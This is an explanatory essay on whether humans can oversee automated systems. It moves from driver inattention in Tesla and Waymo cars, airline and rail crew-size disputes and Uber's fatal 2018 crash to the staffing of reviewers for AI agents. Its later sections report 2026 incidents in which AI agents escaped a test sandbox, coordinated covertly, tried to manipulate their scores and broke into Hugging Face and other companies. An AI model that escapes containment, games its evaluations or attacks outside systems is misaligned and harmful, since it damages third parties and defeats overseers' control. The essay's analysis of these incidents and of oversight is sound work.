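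In autumn 2012 Google lent self-driving cars to employees outside the project to use on motorways. The employees promised to pay attention at all times and knew that cameras were filming them. In a 2015 report, Google described one employee who turned round while the car was travelling at 65 miles per hour to look on the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company had also seen people putting on make-up and one who fell asleep. Google stopped work on features that required a driver to take over, and in 2014 presented a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.

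Google reasoned that people trust a system more as it improves, and therefore watch it less. This can make a better system more dangerous, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one mistake in 100. An uncorrected mistake then occurs every 100,000 miles. Engineers improve the car until it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver now relaxes and misses one in five:

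**10,000 miles ÷ 0.2 = 50,000 miles between uncorrected mistakes**

If a car goes from making a mistake every 1,000 miles to making one every 10,000, but its driver goes from missing one mistake in 100 to missing one in five, the distance between uncorrected mistakes falls from 100,000 miles to 50,000. The car and driver together are then half as safe, even though the car is ten times better. If the driver missed only one mistake in 20, they would go 200,000 miles between uncorrected mistakes, twice as far as before the car improved. Whether supervised driving works therefore depends on how quickly the driver's attention falls as the system improves, which has to be measured.

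Google's trial was weak evidence on that point because its published accounts are mainly anecdotes about its own staff and do not give the share of drivers who stopped paying attention. In 2020, MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported a small independent study. After a month with a Volvo system that steers and controls speed, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as when they began.

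Lex Fridman and colleagues, also at MIT, reached a more favourable conclusion about Tesla in 2019. They filmed drivers in 21 Teslas and judged that the drivers generally stayed alert enough to take over, including in thousands of tricky situations. The drivers covered about 112,000 miles on Autopilot. Even if there had been no serious failures over that distance, the study could not have ruled out, at 95% confidence, one every 37,000 miles or so. Knowing about the cameras may have made the drivers more attentive, although some Google employees were inattentive despite knowing that they were being filmed.

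Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in 2018 that serious accidents on Autopilot almost always involved experienced users, and he blamed complacency. Google and Tesla thus largely agreed that drivers' attention fades, but they responded differently. Google removed the driver from the design, while Tesla kept the driver and relied on warnings and a sensor that detected force on the steering wheel.

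The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2018 that Tesla had rejected eye-tracking cameras, partly because of their cost. Musk replied that the company had rejected them because they were ineffective. In 2021, Tesla began using a camera inside the car to check drivers' attention. The technology might have improved by then, but the change makes Musk's earlier explanation look convenient for the company.

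Regulators found the steering-wheel sensor inadequate. Before a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes, and the system detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's design had allowed this prolonged inattention. It asked six carmakers to develop better ways of checking whether drivers were engaged, and said in 2020 that Tesla was the only one not to have responded.

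The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, finished a larger investigation in April 2024. It linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes and judged that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for what the system let drivers do. In 59 of the 109 crashes it examined in detail, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, so the drivers would have had time to act if they had noticed it. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, but the agency opened another inquiry into whether those warnings were sufficient.

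These crashes do not show how dangerous Autopilot is per mile, because investigators examine crashes and not the journeys that end safely. According to Tesla's figures, its cars crash less often on Autopilot than the average American car does. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. We cannot tell from either the crashes or Tesla's figures whether drivers supervise Autopilot well enough.

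A jury had to decide whether a driver could take over from Tesla's Autopilot in a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla blamed him entirely and pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

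In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the responsibility for the crash to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had a financial stake in the claim that drivers can supervise, since each ten percentage points of responsibility moved from the company to the driver would have saved it $12.9 million in compensation. The verdict does not establish how often drivers in general fail to take over, because the jury decided liability on the evidence in one case.

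By then the two companies' products had become more alike. Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, with remote staff available to advise its cars. In January 2026 Tesla began offering some rides in Austin, Texas, with no employee in the car, though the system it sold to private owners was still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A California judge had found in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" was misleading, and the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. IBM, by contrast, had played down what its computers could do in order to sell them forty-five years earlier.

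Google and Tesla each reached a conclusion that suited its own business. Google had wanted driverless cars from the beginning and had no cars on sale that depended on a supervising driver. When it described the trial in 2015, California was preparing rules for automated cars, and the draft published that December would have required a licensed driver in each one. Google opposed such a requirement, so evidence that drivers stop paying attention was useful to it.

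The order of events still makes Google's judgement somewhat more credible than Tesla's. Google ran the trial while it was considering a product that needed a supervising driver, and gave that product up after seeing the results, so its stake in the product is less likely to explain its conclusion. Tesla had been selling Autopilot for some time before most of the evidence about inattentive drivers appeared, and accepting that supervision fails would have meant restricting a feature customers had already paid for.

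Tesla may also have acted on a sincere technical belief. Musk has long argued that automation will become much safer than human drivers and that delaying it leads to more deaths. On that view, some inattention is acceptable if it allows faster progress, and it makes sense to sell supervised cars to collect driving data. This could explain why Tesla sold Autopilot, but it explains less well why the company relied for years on a sensor that a hand resting on the wheel could satisfy. A better check on drivers would have cost some money but slowed progress only a little.

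## What happens to the judgement when jobs or labour costs are at stake?

Tesla's customers supervise their cars without pay, but airlines, railways and companies that run AI agents usually have to pay people to supervise. In a dispute over crew size, the employer therefore gains if a smaller crew is enough, and the union gains if the work needs a larger one. Regulators have had to settle several of these disputes with little evidence of what the extra crew member contributed.

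### The third seat in the cockpit

From 1948, US rules required a flight engineer as well as two pilots on airliners above a certain weight. In 1965 the FAA began to set the minimum crew by workload instead of weight. It approved the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a large pilots' union, wanted a third crew member, and arbitrators sided with it at some airlines. In August 1980 the FAA approved the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 for two pilots, and ALPA objected. President Reagan appointed a task force after an agreement with the union averted a walkout in March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981).

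The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement had three members: a satellite executive who had once run the FAA, a NASA official and an Air Force general. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) acknowledged that both sides had economic interests but thought they sincerely cared about safety. They argued that a union would lose jobs if unnecessary crew bankrupted the airlines, and that manufacturers would lose sales if their aircraft crashed. But neither risk rules out bias when nobody knows how much a third crew member helps. They also noticed that pilots who flew in crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while pilots who flew in pairs did not. Habit could explain that difference even if no pilot was thinking about jobs.

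Each side had accident statistics to support its position. Boeing calculated that aircraft with two-person crews had the better record. ALPA objected that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body jets, which had more accidents. But in its own comparison, ALPA added turboprops, which also had more accidents, to the two-person group. The FAA had found significantly fewer accidents with two-person crews, although it claimed only that they were as safe as three-person crews. When the task force applied the FAA's criteria consistently, it excluded 50 more accidents, and the difference was no longer significant.

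The task force then analysed 230 American accidents from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Crew-related accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| Per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Three-person crews did 18% worse per departure, but two-person crews did 65% worse per hour, because three-person crews made longer flights. Dividing the rates gives an average flight of about 108 minutes for three-person crews and 55 for two-person crews. Departures are the better measure, since most accidents happen near airports, but an advocate for either side could have chosen the measure that suited it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

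The task force also looked at reports of near-collisions in which a three-person crew saw the other aircraft in time. The third member saw it first in 37% of these cases, compared with the 33% expected if all three were equally likely to see it first. The third member was clearly helping to look out, but the reports can't show whether the pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later anyway.

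McLucas and colleagues found the two safety records statistically indistinguishable and concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe. Failing to find a difference does not prove there is none, but two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures, so a large difference would probably have shown up. ALPA had asked for a more direct test, with crews of two and three handling the same difficult flights in a simulator. The FAA replied that suitable facilities did not exist. The task force accepted that answer for the DC-9-80 but recommended more use of simulators and of ordinary airline pilots in future approvals.

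ALPA now defends the two-person crew that it once opposed. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* says that Boeing required three people on the first 737s, partly because of union policy. But according to the task force's chronology, the FAA had approved the aircraft for two, and an arbitration panel required a third at United Air Lines.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights could then carry fewer pilots, and the idea might eventually lead to airliners with only one pilot. The European Union paid for research into whether this would be safe, and EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, lists the industry's needs among the reasons for the project. *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), from the pilots' union ALPA, attacked the idea a year before the researchers finished.

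Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compared a lone pilot with the usual pair in situations such as turbulence, engine failure and a security threat. Their team interviewed people in the industry, surveyed others and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. In the plan they tested, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear a briefing. They found several problems:

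- A pilot can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. The test procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, but most participants in one experiment found this hard to obey.
- A colleague in the next seat notices that a pilot is incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average. The available sensors are less reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
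- A lone pilot in one simulated emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to, and nobody corrected the mistake until the other pilot returned.
- Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average, which is less than the planned 150 minutes.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The manufacturers had not given them details of some of the systems meant to help the lone pilot, so they could not estimate how well those systems would work. Their conclusion therefore does not rule out a safe design in the future. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, quotes it correctly but adds a much stronger claim, that automation cannot replace the second pilot without compromising safety.

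EASA then paused its work on authorising such flights. AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) links the pause to union opposition and predicts that Airbus will continue its research. Union pressure may have contributed, but AINonline's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that EASA had already said in January that cockpits would need to change first. Grogginess and missing cross-checks would also be problems whether or not pilots were unionised.

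When the evidence is weak, the regulator largely decides the outcome by choosing which side has to prove its case. The evidence was inconclusive in both 1981 and 2025, but the crew shrank in 1981 and stayed the same in 2025. In 1981 the opponents of two-person crews had to show that a third person made flying safer, while in 2025 the manufacturers had to show that one pilot was as safe as two. Both choices were reasonable, because two-person crews had a long record by 1981 and nobody had yet flown airliners under the one-pilot plan in 2025.

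### Two people on a train

In July 2013 a parked oil train ran away and derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. It had a crew of one. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, proposed that most trains should carry at least two people. It admitted that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were safer or less safe than larger ones.

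The Federal Railroad Administration withdrew the proposal three years later, citing the same lack of statistics. In *Train Crew Staffing* (2019), it reported that it had reviewed 17 years of accidents and could not establish that a second person would have prevented any of those involving a one-person crew. Canadian investigators had found that one person could have applied enough brakes at Lac-Mégantic. The agency also thought a crew-size rule would hold back automation.

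They could not calculate an accident rate because they did not know how many miles one-person trains had run, so the same number of accidents could support either side. Suppose these trains had 10 of 200 accidents. If the trains ran 5% of all the miles, they were exactly as safe as other trains. If they ran 10%, their accident rate was about half that of the others, and if they ran 2.5%, it was about double.

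Both sides tried to fill the gap. The railways' trade association paid the consultants Oliver Wyman for two studies, one of which concluded that one-person crews appeared at least as safe as larger ones. Of nearly 1,600 written comments, about 1,545 supported some kind of crew requirement, and most of these came from current or former train crew. One conductor described separating a train after an accident at a crossing so that an ambulance could reach an injured teenager. Such accounts show what a second person can do, but not how often it matters. The number of comments mainly shows how strongly crews felt.

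In SMART's *FRA just reduced the prospects of a safer railroad industry*, rail unions replied that the statistics were missing because the FRA had failed to collect them. The criticism was fair, since the NTSB had recommended in 2016 that accident forms record how many people were in the controlling cab, and the FRA was still discussing this when it withdrew the proposal.

A federal appeals court annulled the withdrawal in 2021. In 2024 the agency adopted a rule that requires two people by default. Small railways have some exemptions, and others may use one person if they show that this is at least as safe. The agency still had no comparison of accident rates by crew size. According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), the agency relied on longer trains, problems with a new automatic braking system, crews' testimony and research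 on their mental workload, which it had considered insufficient in 2019. It also cited a rise of more than 40% between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents due to human factors. But most trains already had at least two crew members, so this rise does not show that one-person crews are more dangerous. The dissenting judge likewise objected that the agency had not linked these accidents to crew size.

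The court upheld the rule by two votes to one in August 2026, and the rule remains in force. The majority held that the agency did not have to wait for enough accidents to produce statistics. Judges defer to agencies in such cases, so the majority decided only that the rule was reasonable, not that two people are safer than one. Party politics doesn't fully explain the agency's changes of mind. Its first proposal lapsed under President Trump and the rule dates from President Biden's term, but the second Trump administration defended the rule in court. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, gave the administration credit for that.

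The Federal Railroad Administration now requires an annual safety report from each railway with special approval for one-person crews. These reports could supply some of the missing data, but they will cover only operations the agency has already judged safe, so they are likely to make one-person crews in general look safer than they are.

### Uber's second operator

Uber's self-driving test cars used to carry two employees, one at the wheel and one who took notes on how the system performed. In autumn 2017 the company cut this to one, saying it could get the same information from the car's logs afterwards. According to the *New York Times*, some employees worried that a person alone would find it harder to stay alert.

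On 18 March 2018 one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

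The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber could have used video recordings to check on its operators but rarely did, and the NTSB concluded that removing the second person had made the effects of this lack of checking worse. It did not find that a second person would certainly have prevented the crash.

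Uber's explanation for the cut was probably true but incomplete. Software can take notes, but a colleague in the next seat can also notice that the driver is watching a phone, even if that is not in the job description. Rutten and colleagues found the same problem in the cockpit, where no available system could do all the informal checking that one pilot does for another. An employer that lists only a job's official tasks will underestimate what it loses by cutting the job, and it has little reason to look for the unofficial ones when the cut saves a salary. No published evidence shows that Uber made the cut to save money. It put two people in each car when it resumed testing in December 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

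### Remote staff and operator bills

Waymo's driverless cars can ask remote staff for advice. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The staff do not drive the cars or watch each one continuously.

Staffing figures also depend on who counts as staff. In 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The *New York Times* reported about 1.5 workers per car, because it counted everyone who supported the fleet. Both figures can be right, but the cars look almost independent under the first and more labour-intensive than taxis under the second.

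Cruise said that its cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time. At 4%, one assistant working without pause could serve 25 cars, so Cruise's ratio of assistants to cars left some spare capacity. But that figure is an average, and sometimes many cars need help at once. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that some waited in the road and held up traffic. If 10% of 3,000 cars requested help together, 70 assistants would have 300 requests to answer.

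Unions have backed laws that would require a person in self-driving vehicles. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, supported a 2023 California bill to require a trained human operator in heavy self-driving vehicles. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The first bill would also have required the state to report on the technology's effects on safety and employment, so its supporters were open about wanting to protect jobs. In Boston, the union supported a 2025 proposal to require a human safety operator in every robotaxi.

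A law of this kind guarantees a job more reliably than it guarantees oversight, because a person at the wheel may not be watching the road. Vasquez was a human safety operator, and the Google employees who stopped watching were also at the wheel. A union that wanted to show its members make these vehicles safer could ask for tests of how often they notice faults introduced on purpose, and for rest breaks and a second operator if they miss too many.

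### How many reviewers does an AI agent need?

Companies that use AI agents face a similar staffing decision, but they can change the answer by adjusting a setting. Suppose that an agent completes 10,000 runs a day, a run being one task from start to finish. Software flags the most suspicious 2% for a person to review, and each review takes 15 minutes:

**10,000 × 2% × 15 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours**

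If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the company needs nine reviewers. If it flags only 0.2% of runs, the work shrinks to five hours a day and one reviewer is enough. The agent is just as dangerous as before, and the company can still truthfully say that a person reviews every flagged run.

The staffing figure does not show how many harmful runs get through. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 runs are harmful and that reviewers recognise every harmful run they see. The figures below for harmful runs caught are invented, but at 0.2% the reviewers would see only 20 runs, so they could catch at most 20 harmful ones however good the software was.

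| Share of runs flagged | Hours of review a day | Reviewers | Harmful runs caught | Harmful runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5 | 1 | 15 | 85 |
| 2% | 50 | 9 | 80 | 20 |
| 10% | 250 | 42 | 95 | 5 |

A manager with a fixed budget will be tempted to choose the first row and conclude that oversight is affordable. Someone who wants to protect reviewers' jobs, or to show that oversight is too expensive, can point to the last row. Moving from the first row to the second catches 65 more harmful runs for 45 more hours of work, or about 40 minutes per additional harmful run caught. Moving from the second to the third catches only 15 more for another 200 hours, or more than 13 hours each. Paying for those 200 hours would be absurd if the harm were badly formatted emails, but might be well worth it if the harm were deleted databases.

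The company can find out which row of the table applies by having people review a random sample of the runs that the software did not flag. Reviewing 20 runs would take five hours a day. In 30 days, the reviewers would check 600 runs and could expect to find about five harmful ones if the company flags 0.2% of runs, or about one if it flags 2%. The sample would double the cost of the cheapest option, so a manager who has already promised savings has a reason not to ask for it.

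## What do AI companies, governments and critics say now, and what does each stand to gain?

On 27 June 2026 a security tool at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to OpenAI's own AI agents, which were taking a test of hacking skill and had improvised a message board that helped them move through the network. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an AI agent of unknown origin had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own agents were responsible.

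By the end of September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the United Nations that people could lose control of AI. President Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a hoax, and critics had accused the companies of using fear to win investors and favourable rules. Each of them gains something if the public agrees with them.

### Assurances about containment

OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the agents off the open internet and apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, so other companies' safety depended on the sandbox. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) describes how the agents found an unknown flaw in the sandbox, got out and attacked Hugging Face while trying to manipulate their scores. METR, an outside evaluator, found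 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact and that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards on highly capable models before their release, but during development it required them only on a still more dangerous class of models. Readers who assumed that the safeguards also covered models in development were mistaken, although OpenAI had not promised that. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who suspects that companies' published safety tests have not represented how the companies use their models.

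Anthropic had a similar gap in monitoring. In July it disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring it applies to public versions. By September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had counted four break-ins. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had been reckless but had not tried to conceal anything. Anthropic benefits from the finding that they did not attempt concealment, so this finding needs outside confirmation more than the admission of recklessness does.

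Outsiders made several of OpenAI's incidents public before the company did. The dates below come from *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Franzen, Axios and Willison, 2026).

| What OpenAI's agents did | When | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted RubyGems, a library of software packages | May | Reuters, 11 September |
| Used a message board to move through the network | Alert on 27 June | OpenAI, 26 August |
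| Broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July |
| Left about 18,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki | Before the break-in | Researchers, September |

OpenAI took 60 days to publish the June alert. A company investigating a security incident has good reasons to wait, since it may not yet know what happened and other firms may still need to repair the flaw. These reasons could explain the delay in July, but they explain OpenAI's handling of the wiki posts less well. OpenAI acknowledged the posts only after they had become public, and *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly commentary, reports that the company had decided not to disclose them.

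OpenAI's account of who noticed the break-in also became less flattering. In July it credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity, and Hugging Face's team with detecting and stopping the attack, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. In August it added the earlier alert, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' activity. The July statement may have been true, but anyone relying on it would have overestimated how well people were overseeing the agents. In June the staff had a warning, enough time and apparently the authority to stop the test, but they misjudged what the warning meant. Stopping would have delayed the company's work, but no published evidence shows whether that influenced them.

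OpenAI also changed its diagnosis. It explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and later as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their task in ways their developers did not want. Engineers can repair a hole in a sandbox, but a misaligned model may look for another one. The later diagnosis is therefore worse for OpenAI, which makes it more believable than the first.

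### A resignation and what it cost

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had left two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held shares in OpenAI.

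Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. He had been at Anthropic for four months and told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety, so his statement that companies under pressure will skip steps in oversight is a forecast. He is more reliable on what he saw himself, for example that models often recognise when they are being tested. If they do, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that people can oversee them outside it.

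Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His statement about the plan deserves more weight than his estimate, because he is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and the company would presumably rather not advertise that it lacks one. A high estimate of the danger makes Hubinger's own field look more important, and nobody can check it against past cases.

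A second Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, resigned three days after Coxon. In *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM*, Choe quotes Benton describing colleagues who feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people will take over if their companies stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if their companies continue. The AI Daily Brief reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

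The signatures are weaker evidence than 1,100 independent judgements would be, because safety-minded companies attract people who already worry about AI. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. The same kind of selection gave the hypothetical manager a team of optimists. On the other hand, these employees see unreleased models, and most of them have salaries or shares that might lose value in a slowdown.

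### Warnings before a share sale

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was now helping to build its successors so quickly that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) reported that security experts doubted this was feasible.

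Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and made the same commitment. On 23 September both men appealed to the UN Security Council, where Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.

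Anthropic and OpenAI were both hoping to sell shares to the public. When a company warns that its product could overpower the world, it also tells investors that the product is powerful, and Anthropic was preparing to tell them that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) quotes Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team. She argues that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, particularly in war. Anthropic replied that it had asked for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

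The media scholar Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also objects that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of its rivals and already used the testing practices it wanted the government to require of them.

A shared limit on the speed of AI development would help whichever company is in front. If a rival needs six months to reach the leader's present position, and a new rule halves everybody's speed, the rival will need twelve months. The rule would also delay the leader's next product, but the leader would keep its present advantage for longer. Amodei himself said that one merit of coordinated pacing is that companies would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage. That makes the proposal easier to adopt, but it also makes his support weaker evidence that he would accept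 a loss for the sake of safety.

Amodei's views on slowing AI changed during the year. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned against "doomerism" and called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but in September he wanted one. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would include speed limits but still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The evidence had changed since January, because the break-in had happened and AI was advancing faster. Anthropic's interests may also have changed as it pulled ahead. We cannot tell from his change of mind alone whether the evidence or the company's interests mattered more.

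In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argues that Amodei wants to warn about AI's dangers while continuing his riskiest research. If he agreed with Coxon, she writes, he would halt that research, especially on agents that build their own successors. She points to the biologists who voluntarily stopped certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and says Anthropic could still be very valuable if it focused on helping businesses use its existing models.

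Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. The argument about rivals is serious, but it could justify continuing at almost any level of danger. It would be more convincing if Anthropic named a test result that would make it stop. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as believing that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed "for much longer". Outsiders cannot tell from either statement when the company would have to stop or slow down.

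Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which looks like a more costly step. But the sacrifice is hard to measure, because investors were nervous and waiting might have brought a better price.

### Governments, Microsoft and the critics

Trump has called talk of AI's risk to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science council, blames the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for calls to slow AI down. AI has driven much of America's recent economic growth, and Trump has made deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to their success. A slowdown shortly before an election would have been awkward for him. Sacks's profession depends on investment in technology.

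These interests do not make their argument about China wrong. Chinese companies may catch up if only American ones slow down. That would be a drawback of slowing down, but it has no bearing on whether people can stop a swarm of agents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued more narrowly at the UN that worries about control do not justify a pause or new global governance. Someone could agree with him and still think the danger is real. The administration's actions have also been less dismissive than Trump's and Sacks's statements. A federal agency tests some companies' models, and a later White House accord supported steps like those Amodei proposed.

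China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and change. China promotes these models itself, and their wider use would help its companies win users abroad. Open-source models make some kinds of oversight harder, because a developer cannot recall or shut down a copy running on somebody else's computer.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that people can keep control if developers choose the right kind of system. He was less confident in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which argued that containing powerful technologies looked impossible but had to be made possible. In November 2025, by then at Microsoft, he announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence" that would stay within limits and serve people. The following month he said that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might escape its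 makers' control. Microsoft sells AI to businesses that need it to be dependable, so it would most like to offer this kind of superintelligence. It also owns about 27% of OpenAI. Nobody can test whether Suleyman's design goal is feasible until somebody builds such a system or at least specifies how people would control it.

Safety organisations also have a stake. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that AI companies are "not really prepared to control" what they are racing to create. A group that campaigns against a danger would find it harder to raise money if the danger turned out to be small. Its funders' interests are more complicated. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of the research on AI safety through the foundation Coefficient Giving, was another early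 investor in Anthropic. Such donors might lose money if the public turned against AI, or gain if people decided to trust only the most cautious company.

The Future of Life Institute had already called for a six-month pause in 2023, when Amodei thinks models were still too weak for a pause to be useful. It would probably have called for caution in 2026 even without the break-in, so its alarm adds little evidence beyond the incident itself, though Aguirre's arguments may still be correct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of AI research, made a better-supported point when he told the Security Council that the companies themselves admit catastrophic risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he called for advanced AI to be licensed. Bengio leads a donor-funded non-profit that is developing a safer kind of AI, and it would probably raise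 money more easily if governments shared his concern.

Academic critics disagree about what the companies are hiding. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that both companies began with sincere fears about corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. On this account, their warnings may be true, but they are poorly placed to act on them. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts the extinction scenarios themselves, which implies that the warnings are exaggerated. He also thinks that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would hold back only one branch of AI.

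Writers like these have less money at stake than the companies, although a distinctive position helps them sell books, lectures and columns. They also lack the access to unreleased models that they would need to judge whether people can stop the next generation of agents, though they can argue about incentives without it.

### Who decides when a weapon fires?

At the UN meetings in September, Secretary-General António Guterres also warned of "killer robots", and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, feared that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. American officials answer such fears by pointing to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a human in the loop. A commander may exercise that judgement by choosing the area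 and the type of target, after which the weapon selects and attacks individual targets by itself.

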